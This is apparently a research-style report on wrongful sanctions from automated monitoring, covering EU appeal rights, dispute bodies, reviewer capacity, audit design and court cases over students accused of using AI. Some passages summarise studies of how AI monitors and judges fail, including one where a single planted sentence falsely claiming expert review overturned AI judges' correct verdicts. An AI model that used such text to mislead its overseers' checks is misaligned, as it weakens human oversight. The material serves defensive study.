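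A platform cannot get around the lack of a target by comparing reversals with its own audit, because the comparison can reveal a faulty audit but does not test moderation. Suppose the platform audits a random sample of removals, estimates that 5 percent are wrong, and puts the upper limit of its margin of error at 6 percent. It sets an alarm to sound if genuine reversals exceed 6 percent of removals. Genuine reversals can never outnumber wrong removals, so the alarm can sound only if more than 6 percent of removals are wrong, which means the audit's limit was too low, or if the platform has miscounted. If moderation gets worse and the audit tracks the decline correctly, the limit rises too and the alarm does not sound.

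EU law requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, along with the method behind them, but does not require them to set an accuracy target beforehand. It also leaves "accuracy" undefined, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. Appeals would then be the figure's only source, so no number of them could contradict it.

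### Applying it to Anthropic's bans

Anthropic's figures do not strictly fit the inequality because the company counts bans and reversals by calendar period, so the two counts do not quite cover the same cases. Some of the 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 may concern bans from 2025, and the company may have decided some appeals against June bans in July or later.

Pooling the three periods reduces the problem, because the only mismatched reversals left are those of bans made before 2025. Most of those probably fell in the first half of 2025, when the company reversed only 1,000 bans in total. Between January 2025 and June 2026, it banned about 13.5 million accounts and reversed 44,700 bans. If a quarter of those reversals were of bans made before 2025 or did not correct a real mistake, about 33,500 would remain, or about one wrongful ban in every 400.

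That is a reasonable minimum, though it depends on a guess about the quarter. The true rate could be many times higher. The published figures also come without an error budget, so there is no target to compare them with.

### European rights to object

A legal right to object does little for people who never use it, so it matters how much of the work of objecting falls to them. Three EU laws divide that work differently: the Digital Services Act (DSA); the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data; and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk.

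| Right | Start date | What the flagged party must do | What the institution must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a moderation decision (DSA, Article 17) | February 2024 for most platforms | Nothing | Explain the decision and the ways to challenge it |
| Internal complaint (DSA, Article 20) | February 2024, except for micro and small enterprises | Complain, usually within six months | Review the decision free of charge, and not by automated means alone |
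| Outside dispute body (DSA, Article 21) | As for internal complaints | Submit the dispute, free or for a nominal fee | Pay the body's fees and engage in good faith |
| Contesting an automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | May 2018 | Ask for a human to intervene, and give a view | Reconsider, free of charge and normally within a month |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | August 2026 in the Act as adopted | Ask | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

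Of these, only the duty to give reasons helps people who do nothing. It informs them of the decision, which removes one reason for not appealing, but it leaves the decision in place.

The GDPR right to contest automated decisions covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automated ban might qualify if the person earns a living through the account, but might not if the person is a casual user. The right applies when the institution relies on a contract or the person's consent to justify automating the decision. If a law authorises the automated decision instead, that law has to provide its own safeguards. An institution can avoid the rule by having a person decide, as long as that person does more than approve the software's suggestion. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that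 producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a monitor's flag that reviewers nearly always follow.

The AI Act gives people a right to have some decisions explained, but not reconsidered. The right covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including some that monitor students during tests or determine who keeps a public benefit, but not ordinary content moderation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. If the rules that define a high-risk system are delayed, the right could have nothing to apply to, so whether people can use it may depend on which timetable is in force.

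None of these rights automatically suspends the sanction while the person waits.

### What outside review has achieved

Of the rights the DSA gives users, access to nearly free outside dispute bodies reduces the cost of an appeal the most. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) explains that these bodies must also be independent. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which is free to users and covers six social media platforms. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Platforms rejected an average of nearly 58 million internal complaints a year in the Act's first two years, so very few users whose complaints were rejected went on to this body.

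A low fee is evidently not enough to make appeals accessible. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and it complains that platforms do not clearly tell users that dispute bodies exist. Eligible disputes grew ninefold over the year, though the centre was also adding platforms and types of dispute.

Its headline result is that it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could examine the content. Most of these cases came from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. The results for flagged parties are lower:

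| Type of dispute | Cases in which the centre examined the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a post that someone had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and more than 5,000 were eligible. The last row is small because, in the great majority of eligible cases, the platform did not provide the last post that led to the suspension when the centre asked for it. Some platforms said they could not find the post, and some sent only the user's profile text.

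If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72 percent of its decisions. The burden of producing evidence is therefore on the platform. But platforms do not have to carry out the centre's decisions, so a user can remain locked out even after winning by default.

Other bodies report similar problems. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reviews the reports of five dispute bodies. User Rights, a German body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. That figure calls for the same caution. Among cases about restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, almost always for the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation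 services, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they also report its failures.

User Rights also tracks the outcomes of its cases. TikTok users got what they asked for in 69 percent of cases, and users of Meta's platforms in fewer than 7 percent. Part of TikTok's result comes from early correction. When a case begins, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before User Rights rules. Across all platforms, 35.8 percent of completed cases ended in such a reversal, although the rate was around 2 percent at one platform and more than half at another.

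Eder and colleagues argue that the fee rule gives platforms a reason to improve, because better decisions would lead to fewer disputes and lower fees. The argument is sound but incomplete. Only a tiny fraction of decisions are disputed, and a platform may find it cheaper to pay the fee and ignore the result than to repair its monitor.

Making default decisions binding would shift more of the burden to the platform, but it would also help some people who broke the rules. If the 35 percent figure were typical of all disputed suspensions, restoring every account for which the platform sent no evidence would bring back almost two rightly suspended accounts for each wrongly suspended one. The cases the centre examined may not be typical, since it saw only those in which the platforms cooperated. Charging the platform a higher fee for each case in which it fails to supply the content would put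 pressure on it without returning accounts to scammers.

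## Reviewing flags with limited staff

When nobody appeals a wrongful sanction, the institution discovers it only if a reviewer looks for it, and reviewers have limited time. Review capacity is the number of cases they can examine properly in a given period. When a monitor produces more flags than reviewers have capacity for, the institution has to decide which flags to leave unexamined and what happens to the people they concern.

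### 300 reviews for 1,000 flags

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 people in a month, 200 of them wrongly, and the institution can review 300 cases. Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose also that the institution sanctions everyone flagged and reviews only appeals. If 10 percent of the innocent and 3 percent of the guilty appeal, it has 44 cases to review. It clears 20 innocent people, and the other 180 stay sanctioned.

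That leaves 256 reviews unused. The institution could instead review 300 flags at random and sanction everyone else who was flagged, or refuse to sanction anyone without a review.

| Policy | Reviews used | Innocent people sanctioned | Guilty people who go free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review appeals only | 44 | 180 | 0 |
| Review 300 random flags, sanction the rest | 300 | 140 | 0 |
| Review appeals, then 256 random flags | 300 | 132 | 0 |
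| Sanction nobody without a review | 300 | 0 | 560 |

Requiring a review before any sanction is better than random review if a wrongful sanction does more than four times as much harm as letting a guilty person go (560 divided by 140). Requiring review also weakens deterrence, because a guilty person who is flagged then has only a 30 percent chance of being sanctioned.

Under the appeals-only policy, hiring more reviewers would not help, because too few people appeal to fill the existing reviewers' time. If clearer notices and a simpler form led 90 percent of the innocent and 15 percent of the guilty to appeal, the 300 reviews would clear 180 innocent people, three times as many as random review would.

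Asking people for a reply before any sanction can create the opposite problem. Suppose 80 percent of the innocent and 40 percent of the guilty reply. The institution then has 480 replies but time to read only 300. If it sanctions the other 180 people anyway, it does so without reading the defences it asked for. If it makes them wait, and the same number of flags arrives each month, the backlog after a year is 2,160 cases, or more than seven months' work.

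### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose that reviewers wrongly uphold 30 percent of the false flags they examine and wrongly clear 10 percent of the correct ones.

| Policy | Innocent people sanctioned | Guilty people who go free |
|---|---|---|
| Review appeals only | 186 | 2 |
| Review 300 random flags, sanction the rest | 158 | 24 |
| Sanction nobody without a review | 18 | 584 |

Requiring a review no longer protects every innocent person. The 18 who lose may also find it harder to clear their names than people sanctioned on a flag alone, because a human reviewer has found against them.

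These error rates also affect whether reviewers should hurry. Suppose they could examine 600 cases a month by working faster, but would make the mistakes above. With random review, the number of innocent people sanctioned would fall from 140 with careful reviewers to 116, because more people would get a review. If every sanction required a review, hurrying would raise the number of innocent people sanctioned from 0 to 36, but reduce the number of guilty people who go free from 560 to 368.

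Clearing someone may also take longer than upholding a flag. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals from an e-commerce company's records. The 19 successful appeals took an average of 4.89 investigative steps, compared with 2.00 for the other eight. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer who must close a fixed number of cases a day can save time by upholding flags.

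### Attention over a long session

Before making its permission classifier the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how carefully people review an AI agent's actions. It paid 1,053 testers to work on code in a test environment and approve or reject the agent's requests to run commands. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the usual request.

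The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

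If reviewers noticed false flags as rarely as these testers noticed dangerous commands, reviewing 300 random flags would clear about 8 of the 60 innocent people in that sample. But the testers had no project of their own to lose, and they saw a stream of routine requests, almost all of which they were right to approve. Someone reviewing flags knows that every case is already under suspicion.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison also covers only missed dangers. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many safe commands the classifier blocks.

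Anthropic's usage data suggest that how closely people review a decision depends on its kind. Users reject 3 percent of an agent's requests for permission to run individual commands, but 39 percent of its proposed plans. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but a reviewer who decides a few substantial questions is probably less likely to approve without thinking than one who decides hundreds of small ones.

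An institution can measure how attentive its reviewers are by adding cases with known answers to their queue, including some false flags. Making 15 of the 300 monthly reviews tests would use 5 percent of its review capacity. The institution would need several months of results to estimate an error rate with any precision, but without them it has little reason to assume that the reviews correct any errors.

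### People given an algorithm's accusation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

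Unlike reading a mammogram, reviewing a misconduct flag can mean accusing someone, which people are often reluctant to do. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 2,040 people to judge whether a stranger's written statement about weekend plans was true. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some worked alone, some saw a lie-detection algorithm's prediction, and some could buy the prediction for five pence. The algorithm was right 67 percent of the time, but it labelled 47 percent of the true statements as lies.

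The published rates give these counts for three groups of 510 people:

| Algorithm's prediction | Accusations | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Available for five pence | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Showing everyone the prediction led to many more correct accusations and hardly any more wrong ones, because only 40 percent of participants who saw an accusing prediction followed it. Among those who had paid for the prediction, 85 percent did. A teacher who runs an essay through a detector because she already suspects the student of cheating may be more like the participants who paid, while an employee working through a queue of flags may be more like those who were simply shown the prediction.

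People can also reject accusations that they should accept. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people invented AI verdicts on statements about events such as car accidents. Participants moved accusing verdicts about 19 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, and moved them further when the AI was more confident. The more accurate of two simulated models would rate a random true statement as more truthful than a random lie 90 percent of the time, but this fell to 76 percent after people adjusted its verdicts.

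None of these participants was a trained misconduct reviewer, and most of the people judging lies were new to the task. Reviewers may be less reluctant to uphold an existing accusation than to make a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Professionals can also use scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised field experiment in child protection, estimates that workers using an algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone. However, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human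 Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An institution therefore cannot tell from its reviewers' expertise, or from how often they disagree with the monitor, whether they disagree in the right cases.

### A second automated check

A second monitor can examine every flag without using any staff time. Suppose it clears 60 percent of the false flags and 5 percent of the correct ones. That removes 120 innocent people and 40 guilty ones from the original 1,000. If accurate human reviewers then examine 300 of the remaining 840 flags at random, 51 innocent people stay sanctioned, compared with 140 without the second monitor. The drawbacks are that the 40 guilty people go free and the software costs money.

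As with a second AI detector, the benefit depends on whether the two monitors make different mistakes. A language model that reads the first monitor's conclusion may simply repeat it.

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this risk in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each completed one step and filed a report, in which they could raise an alarm and name the step where the fault began. Another language model, acting as auditor, read the reports and decided whether there was a fault and which agent had caused it. Some runs had no fault.

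When all the agents stayed silent in such a run, the auditor accused no one in 7,996 attempts. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 percent of runs when the agents ran on one model and 62.6 percent when they ran on another. With the second model, the auditor reported a fault more often after a false alarm (74.7 percent) than when a fault existed (40.4 percent).

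Using runs with a real fault, Arslan then deleted the line in each report that named the suspected step and kept the observations. With the first agent model, this raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1 to 45.2 percent when none of the agents had named the right step, but lowered it from 70.5 to 55.7 percent when at least one had. The gain also appeared with two stronger auditors and in a simulated software-delivery chain, where the loss disappeared.

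Whether hiding the conclusion is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the conclusion is wrong. With the supply-chain figures, hiding it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 26 percent of conclusions are wrong. As an illustration, if the same changes in accuracy applied to the 1,000 flags, reviewers would correct about 82 more false flags but wrongly dismiss about 118 more correct ones. Someone who considers a wrongful sanction twice as bad as a missed offence would still favour hiding the conclusion, even though fewer decisions would be correct overall.

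Giving the auditor tools to check the facts does not remove the problem. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had four AI models judge whether agents had completed tasks such as moving a database, and let them inspect the results themselves. A single added sentence falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make the judges fail good work than pass bad work.

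For the two Claude models tested, the judge in two-thirds to three-quarters of the harmful reversals investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the supposed expert. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The note's wording also mattered. Telling the judge that there was a particular error had far more effect than asking it to check for one. A monitor that feeds an automated reviewer should therefore request a check ("compare this essay with the student's earlier work") and leave out its own verdict, at least until the reviewer has recorded one. Both experiments used artificial cases and AI reviewers, so they do not show how well this would work with people, but it takes little effort to try.

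### Fewer flags and a better order

Raising the monitor's threshold reduces the queue. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the 1,000 flags to 500, of which 40 are false. If reviewers examine 300 flags at random and the institution sanctions the rest, it sanctions 16 innocent people, compared with 140 before. But the monitor misses 340 guilty people whom it previously flagged.

If the institution sanctions nobody without a review, the higher threshold doesn't have this drawback. Reviewers could never have reached most of those 340 cases, and they now spend less time on innocent people, so they find 276 guilty people instead of 240. An understaffed institution that requires a human finding can therefore catch more guilty people by raising its threshold, as long as enough flags remain to keep its reviewers busy.

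British police forces faced this choice with a system that compares a suspect's photograph with about 19 million custody images. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the match threshold after tests showed that the system produced more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The bias fell significantly, and the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56 to 14 percent. The chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

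The Home Office reports around 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have reduced the number needing human comparison from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. The published figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so we cannot tell from them whether the change was worth it. Police must check each match and look for other evidence before acting, but a wrong match can still lead officers to question an innocent person.

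If the number of flags stays the same, the institution can choose which to review first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flags could lead to expulsion and the rest to a request to resubmit, with the same proportion of false flags in each group. Random review would leave 14 of the 20 innocent people in the first group expelled. If reviewers took all the expulsion cases first, they would clear all 20, plus 40 innocent people asked to resubmit, for the same total of 60 as random review. However, people with minor penalties would be less likely to get a review and may collect several penalties that nobody has checked.

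Reviewers could also begin with the decisions most likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked automated hiring decisions by a measure of bias. Reviewing the top 5 percent of decisions found 55 percent of the candidates harmed by bias, while reviewing the same number at random found 6 percent. Such a ranking helps only with the kind of error it measures, so someone wrongly flagged for another reason could remain at the bottom of the queue.

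*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested something similar in a simulated hospital where AI agents allocated beds. An AI auditor reviewed every biased decision when its capacity was unlimited, but 65.6 percent when it was limited to one review per turn. The limit did not make it less accurate on the cases it reviewed, unlike Anthropic's testers, whose attention declined over a session. When the auditor started with refusals and decisions that mentioned a protected characteristic, the share reviewed rose to 91.7 percent with the same capacity. The simulation used one small model and produced few biased decisions, and the apparent rise in the number of biased decisions caught was not statistically significant.

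*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method that sets the review workload according to an error target instead of fixing it in advance. The institution chooses the largest share of errors it will allow to escape review, and the method selects cases for an expert while trying to keep their number low. The guarantee that missed errors stay within this limit does not require accurate confidence scores from the AI system, but it assumes that the expert is always right and that every review costs the same.

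### Checking cases at random

Prioritised review finds more errors per hour than random review, but neither it nor a count of successful appeals shows how many errors remain. If reviewers in the appeals-only example used 100 of their 256 spare reviews on randomly chosen flags that nobody had appealed, they would expect to find about 19 wrongful sanctions. They would clear those people and estimate that roughly 19 percent of unappealed flags were wrong, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. Anthropic's ban statistics do not include an error rate for unappealed bans.

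Reviewers can estimate how much misconduct a monitor misses by checking people it did not flag. Suppose it correctly flags 800 people who broke the rules and misses another 200 among the 9,000 it did not flag. It then catches 80 percent of the guilty, and the base rate among all 10,000 people is 10 percent. A random check of 100 unflagged people would find only about two of the 200, and if it found none, the share of unflagged people who broke the rules could still be around 3 percent. A useful estimate would take many more reviews, nearly all of them of innocent people whom nobody suspected. An institution should therefore use records it already holds for these checks and avoid asking the people checked to prove anything.

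The sample also has to be random in practice. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out conditions under which random audits can put a limit on the hidden errors of an automated fraud system. Every case must have the same chance of selection, and selection must be unrelated to whether the decision is wrong. The institution must choose the reporting period before seeing the errors and set a limit beforehand on how much the error rate may change during that period. A manager who lets reviewers skip difficult files breaks these conditions. The study tested its method on simulated audits, so it does not show how often real institutions would meet the conditions.

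### When more checking does harm

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) explains why checking as much as possible can be a mistake, even for institutions with enough staff. In its model, a firm decides which applicants to accept and how intensively to audit them. Audits deter cheating but sometimes flag honest applicants for it.

Let p be the chance that an audit catches someone who fakes a qualification, and let αp be the chance that it wrongly flags an honest applicant, where α is between 0 and 1. Acceptance is worth u to an applicant and faking costs c. The difference between being accepted and being caught is Δ. Faking stops being worthwhile once:

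p ≥ (u − c) / Δ

Honest applicants stay away if the audits become too intensive, which happens when:

p > u / (αΔ)

Suppose acceptance is worth 10, faking costs 2, Δ is 40 and α is one half. Faking stops when p reaches 20 percent, and honest applicants stop applying when it passes 50 percent. With 500 honest, qualified applicants and 500 unqualified people who could fake, the results are:

| Chance of catching a faker | Fakers accepted | Honest applicants flagged | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
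|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 10% | 450 | 25 | 525 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| 40% | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 (none apply) | 500 |

Correct decisions peak at the lowest level of auditing that deters faking. Beyond that level, no fakers are left to deter, so further audits only flag honest people. Welfare, which also counts the harm of false accusations, peaks at the same level in this model.

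The sharp peak depends on strong assumptions. Applicants know the audit rate and respond rationally to it, the firm commits to that rate in advance, and everyone applies only once. Detection does not depend on how much someone fakes. All potential fakers in this version have the same costs and gains, so they all stop at once. Deterrence must also improve accuracy by more than false flags reduce it. When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti simulated a more varied population, the firm's results and welfare both still peaked at a limited audit level, but the firm's results peaked at a higher level than welfare did.

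The model also leaves out appeals. A good review of each flag before any penalty would lower α, so it would not have the same effect as more auditing. If it halved α in the example, auditing just enough to deter faking would penalise 25 honest applicants instead of 50.

Applicants respond only to the audit rate p multiplied by the penalty Δ, so a firm can halve its audits and double the penalty without encouraging anyone to fake. This would flag half as many honest applicants, but each would lose twice as much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty, and find that a planner who counts this harm would choose more audits and milder penalties than a firm that ignores it. An institution short of reviewers has the same incentive as the firm to audit less and punish more, because a harsher penalty takes no extra staff time to impose.

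## Students accused of using AI

An understaffed university can save time by leaving more of a misconduct case to the student, though it seldom does so openly. Its policy may require it to prove the allegation, while its procedure lets a finding stand unless the student objects, sometimes more than once.

### Who has to act, and when

A typical case has seven steps:

| Step | Who must act | If they do nothing |
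|---|---|---|
| Detector score | The instructor, who decides whether to pursue it | There is no case |
| Report | The instructor, who sends the evidence to a misconduct officer | There is no case |
| Notice | The university, which tells the student the allegation and the evidence | The student cannot answer, and can challenge a later finding as unfair |
| Reply | The student | The university decides on the evidence it has, or counts the silence against the student |
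| Finding | The university | There is no penalty, though the student may be waiting for a mark |
| Appeal | The student | The finding stands |
| Outside review | The student | The university's decision stands |

A student accused of using AI should be cleared if the evidence is weak, even if they offer no defence. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints confirms that the university must prove the allegation, and says it should share all relevant evidence, including detector reports. Once the university has found against the student, the penalty stands unless the student appeals.

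The timing of the finding matters. Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* describes a student, Emily, whose markers gave her a zero and recorded an offence before she could respond. She did not know how to challenge the decision until her mother contacted a lawyer.

A rule against relying on a detector alone also helps more if someone applies it early. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026) reports that 33 percent of the university's hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's report was the only evidence. An officer who read the instructor's report could have closed these cases before they reached the board, without involving the students.

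### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, entered Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme for autistic students helped him with a history essay that November. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero. The judge's decision, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), describes what happened next.

Oelze met Newby on 20 November and asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing program with AI features. Oelze reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had written the essay. But according to Newsday, Newby says he told Oelze that a tutor, not Grammarly, had helped with his grammar.

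Oelze filed a misconduct report the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100 percent. He also thought the essay did not sound like Newby, or like any college student. Newby sent written objections that day too, with results from two other detectors showing a zero percent chance of AI writing.

On 3 December Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be blocked from registering for courses. If he disagreed, he could appeal to LaCombe.

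Oelze wrote to Newby the next day. He had expected LaCombe's team at the integrity office to make its own decision, but it seemed that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The office's notice, however, named Oelze as the person who had decided the case. Newby had already contested the claim once, on the day Oelze made it.

He did so again on 5 December and complained that he had received neither a fair hearing nor an adviser. LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later. He wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that Oelze's evidence met the university's standards.

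Newby sued in July 2025. In January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record, on two main grounds. First, the finding had no rational basis because it rested on Oelze's accusation, which Oelze's own email undermined. Second, Adelphi had not followed its Code of Conduct, which promised students an adviser of their choice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard. Newby had no adviser, and LaCombe had not considered his detector results. Adelphi also promised a right of appeal, but this meant little because the officer who issued the finding also decided the appeal.

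The procedural ground is stronger. In his email, Oelze criticises how the integrity office handled the case but does not say that he was wrong about the essay. Adelphi had maintained in its defence that Turnitin's detector is accurate, but Marber did not decide that question or who wrote the essay.

Newby's own detector results were not strong evidence either, because a student can try several detectors and submit only the favourable results. LaCombe should still have considered them and explained what weight he gave them. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) describes a complaint in which an MBA student was the accuser, using a detector to argue that AI wrote part of a marker's feedback. The OIA applied the same caution, accepting that the university could give more weight to the marker's account because detectors can be unreliable.

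Newby won almost 14 months after the finding, and his mother told Newsday that the case cost the family a six-figure sum. Marber did not order Adelphi to repay any tuition or costs. The penalty was a workshop, but the Newbys sued because a second finding could have led to expulsion.

A student who goes to court can also lose her privacy. A student suing the University of Michigan over discipline for AI use cannot do so anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Even if she wins, anyone who looks up her name may find the accusation. Internal appeals are cheaper and sometimes work. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F that way.

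### Public and private universities

Marber relied on Adelphi's own promises because the US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds public institutions, not private ones. For public schools, the leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Goss v. Lopez* (1975). As the Goldwater Institute's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the rule, a school that suspends a student for ten days or fewer must tell her what she is accused of, explain the evidence, and give her a meaningful opportunity to tell her side. Longer suspensions and expulsions may require "more formal procedures", such as a lawyer and the questioning of witnesses.

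*Goss* does not settle who must prove what, but it requires a school to give the student more than a bare accusation. FIRE, an American civil-liberties group, describes a college that answered a student's request for more detail by pointing back to the original charge letter. A federal judge found the notice insufficient on the facts alleged and refused to dismiss the student's lawsuit.

In New York, a court reviewing discipline at a private university asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. This standard protects students at universities that promise a lot, but it also gives a university that fears lawsuits a reason to promise less. If Adelphi's code had not mentioned advisers, Newby could not have won on that point, though he could still have argued that the finding was irrational.

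Some states set a higher minimum. California requires private schools to follow a "fair procedure", which includes notice of the charges and a chance to respond, according to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026).

### The Minnesota expulsion

The University of Minnesota, which is public, imposed a much harsher penalty than Adelphi but held a full hearing first. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour exam in August 2024 under instructions that banned AI tools. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that Yang's answers did not resemble his earlier writing and contained ideas that his classes had not covered. When the graders compared the answers with ChatGPT's, they found near-identical examples and phrasing, and several exact matches.

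Yang denied the allegation in a 35-page reply. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the university then offered him a choice between an informal resolution, which meant expulsion, and a formal hearing. At the hearing he had an advocate, and both sides presented exhibits and questioned witnesses.

A University of Minnesota panel voted 5–0 that Haishan Yang had broken the conduct code by using AI, and it expelled him (McKenzie, 2025, *Haishan Yang vs. University of Minnesota*). A vice provost who had not sat on the panel heard his appeal and upheld the decision. The expulsion also ended Yang's student immigration status, and with it his right to remain in the United States.

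The panel cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, Yang's excuses and inconsistent testimony, and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It also had a detector score but did not rely on it. A federal court rejected Yang's due process claims in October 2025. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion because substantial evidence supported the finding.

A university can meet that test more easily than it could win at a new trial, because the court did not decide for itself whether Yang had used AI. Some of the evidence is questionable, since graders can be confident and wrong about AI writing, and a student facing expulsion may give inconsistent answers for reasons other than guilt. The ChatGPT comparison is better evidence, but its strength depends on how often honest candidates' answers also match ChatGPT's. Two people answering the same exam question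 may well pick the same standard example, though they are unlikely to share long passages word for word. The graders could have measured how often such matches occur by running the same comparison on the other candidates' answers.

Yang's advocate tried to test the comparison by generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing. The chair stopped him because the panel "does not create new evidence". Yang had months of notice and could have prepared such a test beforehand. But expecting him to do so made the student responsible for testing the university's method, while the panel needed only to think misconduct more likely than not. Awdry advises that more serious outcomes call for stronger evidence, which would favour requiring more proof in a case like this.

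### Complaints in England and Wales

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) cannot clear a student, but it can uphold a complaint because a university gave poor reasons for its decision. In July 2025 it published summaries of five complaints from students whom universities had accused of using AI. It upheld two in full and one in part, and rejected one. The fifth was settled. The OIA published these cases as lessons for universities, so they do not show how often accused students win. It also suspects that students with light penalties are less likely to complain.

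In two of the cases, a student could not respond properly because the university had withheld evidence. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes one involving an autistic student. The panel compared the suspect essay with the student's earlier work but did not share everything it relied on, and it did not properly consider the student's planning notes. A detector had previously flagged another of the student's essays, and the university had accepted that the student wrote it. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

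An international student received none of the evidence before a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. The examiners tested the student's knowledge of the subject but did not ask how the student had written the coursework. The OIA decided that the viva alone was not enough for a finding.

Another panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. The panel also had not considered any notes or drafts, although the university's procedure called for them. The OIA accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help.

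A postgraduate accused of using AI gave the university earlier versions of an essay and the correct sources for some apparently invented references. The university still upheld the allegation. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) was concerned that the university had not explained why it found this evidence unconvincing, and the university agreed to reconsider. Requiring students to supply drafts does little to help honest students unless the university must also explain what is wrong with the drafts it rejects.

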